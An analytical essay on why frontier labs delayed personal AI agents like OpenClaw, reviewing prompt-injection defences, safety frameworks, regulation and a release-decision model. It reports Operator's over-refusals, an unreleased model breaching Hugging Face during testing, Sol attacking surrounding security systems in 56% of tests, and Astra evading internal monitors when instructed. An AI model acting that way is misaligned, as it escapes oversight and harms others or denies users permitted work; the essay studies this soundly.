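In January 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed launching its agents because of prompt injection. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* recounts an OpenAI employee's explanation that an agent in control of a computer is exposed to more attacks and can do more damage if one succeeds. Some OpenAI staff were surprised at Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the same danger and advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data.

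Around the same time, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. He said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same, according to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). TechBriefly's *OpenAI plans January launch for autonomous AI tool Operator* (2025) quotes him as imagining the "negative reactions". This is about the closest a senior person at a lab has come to publicly naming reputation as a concern. But Zaremba was also attacking a competitor and defending his own company's lateness, so his remark is only moderate evidence about why OpenAI waited.

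It is also unclear how long OpenAI waited. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch in January, and it did. Any safety delay must have come mostly before that plan, or else "delay" just meant that OpenAI released three months after Anthropic.

OpenAI released the agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes its safeguards:

- Access went to a limited group of users first, so that OpenAI could watch real use before widening it. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave safety as its reason for going slowly.
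- Operator refused some tasks outright, such as banking transactions and trading stocks. In a test with synthetic examples it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.
- It asked for confirmation before steps like sending an email or completing a purchase. Across 607 test tasks it asked in 92% of the cases that called for it.
- On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
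- A separate monitor looked for prompt injections on the screen and could stop the run.

The safeguards reduced but did not eliminate prompt injection, the problem that had reportedly caused the delay. OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios in which injections had worked on earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them without mitigations, 47% with only warnings in the model's instructions, and 23% with the final version. OpenAI judged just one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. Willison was sceptical at the time and expected new attacks to succeed once more people tried.

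OpenAI deliberately tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release, which also made it more likely to refuse ordinary requests. On a standard test, it avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

Watch mode, the most relevant safeguard for comparing Operator with OpenClaw, required people using Operator on their email to watch it work. OpenClaw's appeal was that it worked through the inbox while its owner did something else. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* shows that the company kept watch mode, confirmations and the monitor when it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025. Under its own rules at the time, OpenAI could not have released an assistant that answered email overnight with no one watching.

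Despite its caution, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI had said too little about prompt injection at the launch, and OpenAI's security chief then posted a long explanation. OpenAI later found a new class of injections through its own automated attacks and updated the agent (OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*). OpenAI had therefore released an agent with a known, unsolved weakness about a month before Steinberger published his code, and it kept strengthening the defences while people used the agent.

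Anthropic's conduct is a further problem for Steinberger's claim, because a big company worried about what could go wrong and still released a working harness for general computer control, 13 months before OpenClaw. The harness was sample code in Anthropic's 2024 release, meant for developers rather than the public. Anthropic's *Computer use* describes it as having a web interface, example tools, an agent loop and a container to run it in. The container kept it away from the user's own files, and Anthropic also advised using a dedicated virtual machine, restricting internet access and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks.

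Labs released agents with many of OpenClaw's abilities, but they kept removing the combination that made OpenClaw feel new, which was running unattended with broad permissions and access to everything.

### Explanations that don't involve caution

Before late 2025, models may not have been good enough to make an always-on assistant a good product, however safe it was. In October 2024 Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, while the next best system scored 7.7% and people typically scored 70–75%. Anthropic called Claude's computer use slow and often error-prone. Steinberger saw models improve a great deal during 2025. His automated attempts to convert part of a program into another programming language all failed at first, but when he tried again four or five months later, OpenAI's Codex got it basically right overnight from a single prompt.

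Better models explain why nobody had a good agent tool in the spring, but not why an individual had one before the labs did in November. Labs can use their own models before outsiders can, so the improvement should have helped them at least as much as it helped him.

The labs may also have had evidence that people didn't want general agents. The Information reported that ChatGPT Agent fell from four million weekly paying users to under one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped 10% of weekly ChatGPT users would use it, and the company halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. A person with knowledge of the project said people didn't quite know what to do with a general agent that used a browser. A manager who saw those numbers in autumn 2025 could reasonably have moved engineers to coding tools, where demand was obvious. Safeguards may have been partly responsible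 for the low demand, since an agent that needs constant supervision saves less time, but the source didn't mention this.

Labs have misjudged demand before. Willison recalls a 2023 Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Steinberger didn't need to forecast demand because he wanted the assistant for himself, and one satisfied user was enough for him to carry on.

OpenClaw also works with any lab's model, which makes it an odd thing for a lab to build. Steinberger told Fridman that he had set up OpenClaw with a paid Claude subscription for a friend who wasn't a programmer. Within days the friend had upgraded to the $200-a-month plan. Anthropic then blocked him for using the subscription this way, and he switched to the Chinese lab MiniMax for $10 a month. Switching took little effort because OpenClaw worked with both labs' models, and the cheaper model was apparently good enough.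 After OpenClaw took off, investors began to worry that models were becoming interchangeable. In *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compared the model to an engine and the agent framework to the car. Some in the industry disagreed that models were becoming less important.

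This is a strong reason for a lab not to publish a neutral assistant, but a much weaker reason not to publish one tied to its own model, which would have kept customers with the lab. OpenAI's decision to open-source Codex also suggests that labs are willing to publish a harness when they expect it to bring people to their models.

Large organisations are also slow. Steinberger ran between four and ten coding agents at once and made about 6,600 changes to the code in January 2026 alone. He didn't have to agree a plan with anyone. A lab has to decide who owns a product, how to support it, how much computing it may use and how it fits with other products that do something similar. Safety review accounts for some of the delay, but a lab could cut every safety check and still take months to release a product.

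### What would tell these explanations apart

The best evidence would be internal records of a working prototype of an unattended assistant, a review that stopped it, and the reviewers' reasons. Such documents sometimes become public. The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* exposed an October 2022 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a release would help discourage others from releasing similar models. No comparable document about a personal agent is public, so outsiders have to judge the explanations by their predictions.

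If labs held back mainly out of caution, they should have released their tools when security defences improved. If they held back because the models were too unreliable, they should have released them when a new model became reliable enough, and their earlier prototypes should have failed at ordinary tasks rather than at security tests. If they had underestimated demand, they should have released them soon after someone else showed that people wanted the product.

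The timing best fits the explanation that large labs misjudged demand. OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026, and by March every major AI company was racing to build a safer version for businesses, according to Tech Brew. Nobody had solved prompt injection in those two months, but hundreds of thousands of people had shown they wanted such a tool, and competitors could see it too. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it already had Cowork on the market by early February. Steinberger, a competitor, told Handelsblatt that Cowork could do only ten per cent as much as OpenClaw, an estimate that fits with Cowork's tighter limits.

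A product's features are also evidence of the lab's motives. A lab worried about harm would restrict what its agent can access and what it can do unattended, while a lab worried mainly about losing customers would restrict which models the agent can use and might give it broad permissions. In 2025 the labs restricted their general agents in both ways, so they probably had both motives.

Labs sometimes explain publicly why they hold back. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, saying it considered the model too dangerous to release (Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*). In August OpenAI paused some work after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. No lab made a similar announcement about a personal assistant in 2025. Labs that want credit for restraint can announce it, so the lack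 of announcements is evidence against caution as the explanation for holding back. But the evidence is weak, because companies rarely announce products they decided not to build.

The evidence suggests that caution shaped the agents that labs released. Steinberger is probably right that a lab would not have published OpenClaw as he did, with loose defaults and no security plan until it already had users. There is much less support for his idea that worry was the main reason no lab offered a similar personal assistant.

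### The case for releasing

Caution also has drawbacks. *Developing a computer use model*, which Anthropic published when it launched computer use in October 2024, makes the case for early release. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the danger depends on how capable the model is. The Claude model of the time needed only the safeguards of AI Safety Level 2, the second step on Anthropic's scale of precautions. Future models might need Level 3 or 4 because they could contribute to catastrophes, and computer use might make those risks worse. Anthropic therefore thought it better to add the ability early and deal with the problems while the stakes were lower than to introduce it in a much more dangerous model.

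The forecast was right. Seven months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under level 3 protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If Anthropic had waited a year to try computer use, it would have been learning about mistaken clicks and hostile web pages on a model that already needed stronger safeguards against misuse.

One weakness of the argument is that a lab can use it to justify every release, because today's stakes are always lower than tomorrow's as long as models keep improving. The argument also ignores how a release affects other companies. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, noted that computer use would draw attention and money to the field and increase competition. The reviewer still concluded that Anthropic had done nothing wrong in this case.

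Anthropic's argument for early release also depends on the lab being able to learn from the release and act on what it learns. Anthropic released a beta through its own service, where it could see misuse, add filters and steer Claude away from certain tasks. With the US election two weeks away, for example, it discouraged Claude from posting on social media and registering web domains. Someone who publishes an open harness sees only what users choose to report and can't make them install a fix. The argument therefore supports early, limited releases much more than it supports publishing something like OpenClaw.

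Another advantage of open code is that strangers can inspect it, so more people look for flaws than when a lab tests its product only with vetted outsiders. Steinberger told Fridman that having the whole security world scrutinize his project at once was a bit much, but that he was getting a lot of free security research. He arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every skill in the public directory. One researcher sent a fix along with a complaint, and Steinberger brought him into the project.

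Someone still has to fix the flaws that researchers find, however. Most researchers sent Steinberger reports without fixes, and in February he had a backlog of around 3,000 proposed changes while still doing most of the work himself. Attackers can also read the code, and reading it doesn't reveal the most stubborn weakness, prompt injection, which comes from how the model treats text. *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, flyingpenguin's critical reply to the Fridman interview, compared the project to Telnet, an old program for controlling computers remotely that sent passwords unencrypted. The critic objected that skills ran without signing or isolation, and that Steinberger had responded to the arrival of inexperienced users by saying "the cat's out of the bag". The last complaint is a little unfair, because he also told Fridman that security was his next priority.

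User freedom is another argument for open release. Anyone who dislikes how OpenClaw behaves can change it, and many people who had never programmed made their first open-source contribution through it. An adult who understands the risk and wants an assistant that can do everything has a reasonable complaint against a company that insists on watch mode. This argument is strongest for harm to the user's own files and money, and much weaker for harm to the people who correspond with the user, since they never agreed to the risk. Anthropic asks developers who build on computer use to inform end users of the risks and get their consent, but not to get consent from the people who write to those users.

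Steinberger put the point about freedom more simply to AFP: "if you build a hammer … you can hurt yourself." The comparison works as an argument against keeping every tool that can cause harm off the market. But it fails to account for two differences, because agents are harder to predict than hammers and can take instructions from strangers.

Steinberger told AFP that he had chosen not to make OpenClaw simpler to install so that people would stop and read about prompt injection and the mistakes AI can make. When newcomers asked him what a terminal was, he told them they shouldn't use OpenClaw yet. He told Fridman he would make it easier only once he felt confident recommending it to his mother. This resembles staged release, in which a developer opens a tool to some groups before others, but he had no way to enforce it. Many of the newcomers installed OpenClaw anyway. By March, he told AFP,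 a "whole cottage industry" was selling easier ways to install it. One company, AI.com, had advertised a secure version that needed no technical skills during the Super Bowl in February. Willison, in *4 posts tagged "peter-steinberger"*, found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name so far.

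## What the labs' own safety rules require before an agent is released

Steinberger could decide alone when OpenClaw was ready, but frontier labs have safety frameworks, which are published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab deploys it. These frameworks are probably not why the labs didn't publish a tool like OpenClaw. They deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and very large cyberattacks, and an assistant leaking its owner's mail is far less severe.

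### How serious a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If one malicious email reached a million agents and each owner lost $1,000, the total loss would be $1 billion, which would be a disaster for the company responsible but less than a hundredth of OpenAI's threshold.

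OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused without frontier AI, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The capability most relevant to agents is carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI puts it on a separate list of capabilities that it studies but has set no thresholds for. It affects a release only when a model has already reached a threshold in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI must then assess its safeguards against the model causing severe harm on its own.

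Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, concerns harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds include help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Anthropic's concern with the last of these is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, although the description also sounds a lot like OpenClaw. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first for AI used inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

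Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise addresses "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models.

Labs have other rules for smaller harms. OpenAI describes its framework as part of a broader set of safety measures, and Anthropic has a usage policy. Operator's confirmations and watch mode dealt with mistaken purchases and prompt injections, which are far below the level of severe harm. But a lab can change a product safeguard like watch mode much more freely than a requirement in its published framework. If safety concerns did stop a lab from building an unattended assistant in 2025, they most likely came up in ordinary product review.

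### What prompts an assessment, and who decides

OpenAI's framework covers new and changed deployments that could plausibly cross one of its capability thresholds, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives as examples every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier, including significant ones that only its staff use. The framework also covers major changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding significant features, so it can apply to a product as well as a model.

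An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It has decided beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts.
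3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

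The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. In both cases the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from when this version appeared, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

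Anthropic's policy originally contained a firmer commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In February 2026, ten days after Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two sets of measures. It plans to carry out the first whatever other companies do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

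Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which describe its models' capabilities and safeguards and explain whether the benefits of training or deploying them justify the risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. Under its recommendations for the industry, one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't necessarily need a new one for each release.

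Google DeepMind's rules also depend on whether a model reaches set levels of capability. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the April 2026 revision raised the standard of security against misuse, but calls its new section on governance thin. It finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
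|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Harms covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities |
| What matters for an assessment | A deployment that could cross a capability threshold | Capability and usage thresholds | Capability levels of frontier models |
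| Who judges | Chief executive, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse | Anthropic, which aims for outside review of its Risk Reports | Google DeepMind, mostly internally |

### The rules under pressure

By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. Separately, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, another unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework.

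For that level, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and it held many other jobs until they could meet a stricter security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a new version of the framework was on the way.

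OpenAI released Astra before the new version of its Preparedness Framework was ready. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, but OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Late that month, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest published.

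So the framework, or at least the concern behind it, can delay a release and limit who gets the riskiest features. But OpenAI can also decide a lot as it goes along. In this case, it developed and approved its safeguards for a Critical model within weeks, using a document it had already said it would need to revise.

Rules that mostly take effect just before release can also miss what an agent does earlier. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, before any deployment, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring at the time didn't cover every training or test run in which models used tools.

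### When only the harness changes

A new harness can make a model far more useful without changing the model itself. Under the frameworks, labs deal with this partly by testing models with good harnesses. OpenAI tests with "the best presently-available scaffolds" (another word for harnesses) and uses a version of the model that rarely refuses. If a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack under those conditions, a hobbyist's harness probably won't enable it to.

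The word "presently" is the weak point, because harnesses improve after the test. OpenAI accepts that any single test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". OpenAI therefore decides when to reassess, and a new harness published by someone else doesn't automatically start a review.

If OpenAI itself published a new harness, its rules could require a fresh assessment under the clause on agentic systems or the one on "significant new features". That would apply only if the harness had a plausible chance of taking the model across a threshold whose risks no earlier report had addressed. An assistant that answers WhatsApp messages probably wouldn't qualify. Steinberger's first prototype made Claude Code easier to reach and eventually let it handle more of a person's affairs, but it's hard to see how that would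 have helped anyone build a weapon. In an ambiguous case, the Safety Advisory Group would decide whether the framework applied.

An open harness could affect the safeguards more than it affects the capability tests. OpenAI lists sandboxing, restricted credentials, limited internet access and human approval of the agent's actions among the ways to contain a misaligned model, and whoever controls the harness controls most of these. Suppose OpenAI's case for releasing a High-capability model depended on approval prompts in its own products. OpenClaw users could run the same model without those prompts, and the Safeguards Report would no longer describe how people were using the model. Swapping the harness would matter much less if the report relied mainly on the model's own refusals and monitoring on OpenAI's servers.

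With Astra, OpenAI took on more of the protection itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools. If the monitor stops an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review it and continue. OpenAI explained before the launch that if the request comes through the API, as it usually would from an independent harness, the task stops. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore don't have to build or agree to anything for this safeguard to apply to their users.

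This monitoring is a better answer to the harness problem than assessing every new tool afresh, which no lab could keep up with. It still has limits. OpenAI estimated that similar monitoring during training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to try. When a model runs in someone else's harness, OpenAI may not be able to tell which actions the user has authorised. For example, the owner of an OpenClaw agent may well want it to delete 2,000 emails. The monitoring also can't cover users who switch to a model with open weights.

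Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind treats a new harness as crossing a threshold by itself. Anthropic's threshold for systems with extensive access comes closest, because a system's access depends on its harness and the user's permissions. In practice, that threshold would apply to an agent running a lab's research long before it applied to one managing a household's calendar.

### When a competitor is less careful

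Safety measures take time and lose customers, so a lab may not want to adopt them if a competitor ignores the same danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this concern into their rules.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a tracked area if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then make the change only if:

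- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI treats this as a question of "marginal risk", meaning the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. The first condition gets easier to meet as the competitor's behaviour gets worse, because a second dangerous model may add little harm if one is already available to everyone. The third condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but it would let OpenAI drop to just above that developer's level.

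Competitors could also influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the advisory group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", so a competitor's carelessness could affect the decision. OpenAI doesn't have to announce anything when the group does this.

OpenClaw wouldn't meet the clause's conditions, because Steinberger wasn't a frontier developer and the harness he released contained no model. So OpenAI couldn't have cited his loose defaults as grounds for weakening its protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI also wouldn't have needed the clause to publish a similar assistant that didn't cross a threshold.

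Anthropic's 2026 revision takes almost the opposite approach to competitors. Anthropic aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when "we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

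The two policies differ in practice when a lab isn't sure how careful its competitors are, which is presumably most of the time. OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force until it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's stricter commitments don't take effect until it is confident that competitors are being careful. Anthropic does plan some measures regardless of what competitors do, such as keeping its protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as strong as they are now. Those plans are a firmer guide to what Anthropic will do under pressure than the recommendations are.

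OpenAI has to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause, so its use should be easy to spot. The company didn't invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, where it justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards. Anthropic says in its July 2026 text that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", but it had still rewritten its policy to prepare for it. Economists' models of racing help with the separate question of how much a rival's likely behaviour should affect a release.

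### Laws on frontier developers

Some of these rules now have legal force. According to GovAI, the labs' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws adopted the frameworks' focus on large models and very serious harms.

SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act also covers frontier model developers. In Europe, providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

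OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the Californian and European rules. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

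This brings agent tools a little closer to what the law covers. The loss in the earlier example of a million agents would be right at the $1 billion threshold, and one email sent to everyone could arguably count as a single incident. However, OpenAI calls most of its risk levels for loss of control exploratory, and they measure how capable and deceptive a model is rather than how many mailboxes people have connected to it.

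An independent harness generally falls outside these frontier rules. Steinberger didn't train a model, so he wasn't a frontier developer under SB 53 or a provider of a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. Buying access to someone else's model through an API doesn't change that. The AI Act also has rules for systems built on top of models, but it exempts much free and open-source software unless the system is high-risk, does something the Act bans, or has to meet its transparency requirements. Product liability law could still apply where these laws don't.

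The lab that supplies the model still has a duty under European rules that comes closer to addressing the harness problem than anything in the voluntary frameworks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. A popular open harness could plausibly count as a new integration. But the duty concerns systemic risk, so OpenAI would have little to revise if the harness only made one person more likely to lose their files.

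### What labs disclose about their agents

Outsiders can check some of this against what developers publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agent systems. It records each system's components, uses and risk management, based on public information and correspondence with developers. Developers generally provided plenty of information about what their agents could do, but only limited information about safety.

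*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used and highly agentic products. It includes information in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It was designed for depth rather than breadth, so it is a better guide to major products than to hobby projects. Because the criteria for including a system changed from the previous edition, comparing totals between the two editions wouldn't reliably show whether developers had become more open.

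The largest labs have since published a good deal about individual models, including OpenAI's results for Astra on several kinds of agent behaviour. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

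Some of the disclosures were unfavourable. In its launch-day summary, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. It also described Astra as significantly more robust than Sol to prompt injection, but gave no success rate and left the details to the full system card.

Even a detailed system card mostly describes how a model behaves in the lab's own tests. Someone choosing a model for OpenClaw needs to know how it behaves with OpenClaw's permissions, memory and downloaded skills. Wei and colleagues measured this, but only for older models. Labs could run the same kind of test on popular open harnesses before each model release and publish the results, but their current frameworks don't require it.

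## How a rival's likely release changes the decision

If a lab holds back an agent tool, a competitor may release a similar one a month later. The lab then loses customers, and the public faces much the same danger as if the lab had released its tool first. A lab therefore has to guess what others will do before it can judge what holding back would achieve.

### A simple release rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and no lab is known to use it. Suppose a lab releases a tool whenever

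*b + qc > ph*

where *b* is the lab's gain from releasing, *q* is the chance that a rival releases anyway, *c* is the lab's loss from being late, *p* is the chance of a serious incident, and *h* is the cost of that incident to the lab.

Suppose a lab gains *b* = 20 by releasing, and loses *c* = 60 if a rival releases and it doesn't. Releasing also carries a probability *p* = 0.05 of an incident that does *h* = 1,000 in harm, so the expected harm is 50. If no rival is going to release, the lab holds back, because the gain of 20 is less than the expected harm. If a rival is certain to release, the lab releases, because it gains 20 and also avoids the loss of 60. The lab switches from holding back to releasing when *q*, the probability that a rival releases, passes 0.5.

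A lone developer might face the same numbers but lose only 10 in an incident. The expected loss then falls to 0.5, and the developer releases the tool regardless of what rivals do. The lab and the developer agree on how likely an incident is and differ only in how much they would lose from one.

The lab's switching point moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Expected cost of an incident | The lab releases if *q* is above |
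|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 |
| Better defences cut *p* to 3% | 30 | 0.17 |
| *p* turns out to be 7% | 70 | 0.83 |
| Being late costs only 40 | 50 | 0.75 |
| An incident costs 2,000 | 100 | It never releases |

A modest improvement in defences can therefore change the decision as easily as a sharp increase in competition. A lab that releases an agent soon after a rival does may have given in to pressure, or it may just have finished the safeguards it was waiting for.

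Suppose next that two identical labs are watching each other. If both hold back, neither gains nor loses. If both release, each gains 20 and expects to lose 50, so each is 30 worse off. A lab that holds back while the other releases loses 60. Each lab therefore does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to release or for both to hold back, although both labs prefer that nobody releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If both are holding back, a believable rumour that one plans to release could be enough to make both release.

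The lone developer makes the better outcome much harder to keep. If customers would leave the labs for the developer's tool as readily as for a competitor's, *q* is effectively 1 for both labs, and both release.

The rule leaves out several things:

- It counts harm only through the lab's exposure, meaning the share of the harm's cost that falls on the lab. If an agent leaks mail from a user's friends, the rule ignores them unless they sue or complain loudly.
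- It treats release as all or nothing, when a lab can accept a smaller gain for a lower chance of an incident.
- It takes *q* as fixed, although a lab's own release makes rivals more likely to follow.
- It assumes an incident costs the same whoever went first. If a rival's earlier release cut the cost to 600, because the public had become used to such incidents, the switching point would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

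The rule is also backwards for some people, who become less likely to act when *q* is high. Steinberger put off building his assistant for half a year because he expected the labs to build one. He mainly wanted such an assistant to exist, so a rival's release would have satisfied him. Commercial labs are rarely satisfied by a competitor's product.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

If somebody else was about to release the same thing, a lab can also argue that its own release would add little harm, in other words that it has a low marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess it for models with public weights. They ask how much such a model adds to deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps:

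1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is already.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

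In one of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, fake sexual images, they judged it considerable because open models let amateurs make images of specific people. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, long before OpenAI rated one of its models Critical for cybersecurity, so it needs redoing.

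Applied to agent tools, the method shows that OpenClaw's availability is an incomplete defence for releasing another agent, because a lab's version would reach people who would never have installed OpenClaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenClaw has a million users and 1% of them suffer a serious incident each year. A lab releases a safer assistant with a rate of 0.2%. Half a million OpenClaw users switch to it, which prevents 4,000 incidents a year. But five million people who had no agent before also sign up, which causes 10,000. The release adds a net 6,000 incidents a year, even though the lab's assistant is five times safer than OpenClaw.

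If the release brought in fewer new users, it would make people safer overall. The effect depends on who adopts the tool, which a lab can estimate better than outsiders can, but still not very well.

The added risk of an open release also depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with either the status quo or a restricted release. A lab's open harness might add little risk when OpenClaw already exists, yet be much riskier than the same assistant offered only through the lab's own service. A lab that wants to publish will prefer the comparison with the status quo.

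They say their method is not a complete rule for release decisions. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for the downsides of holding back, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It was also designed to assess deliberate misuse, so Summer Yue's deleted email would need a separate assessment because nobody was attacking her.

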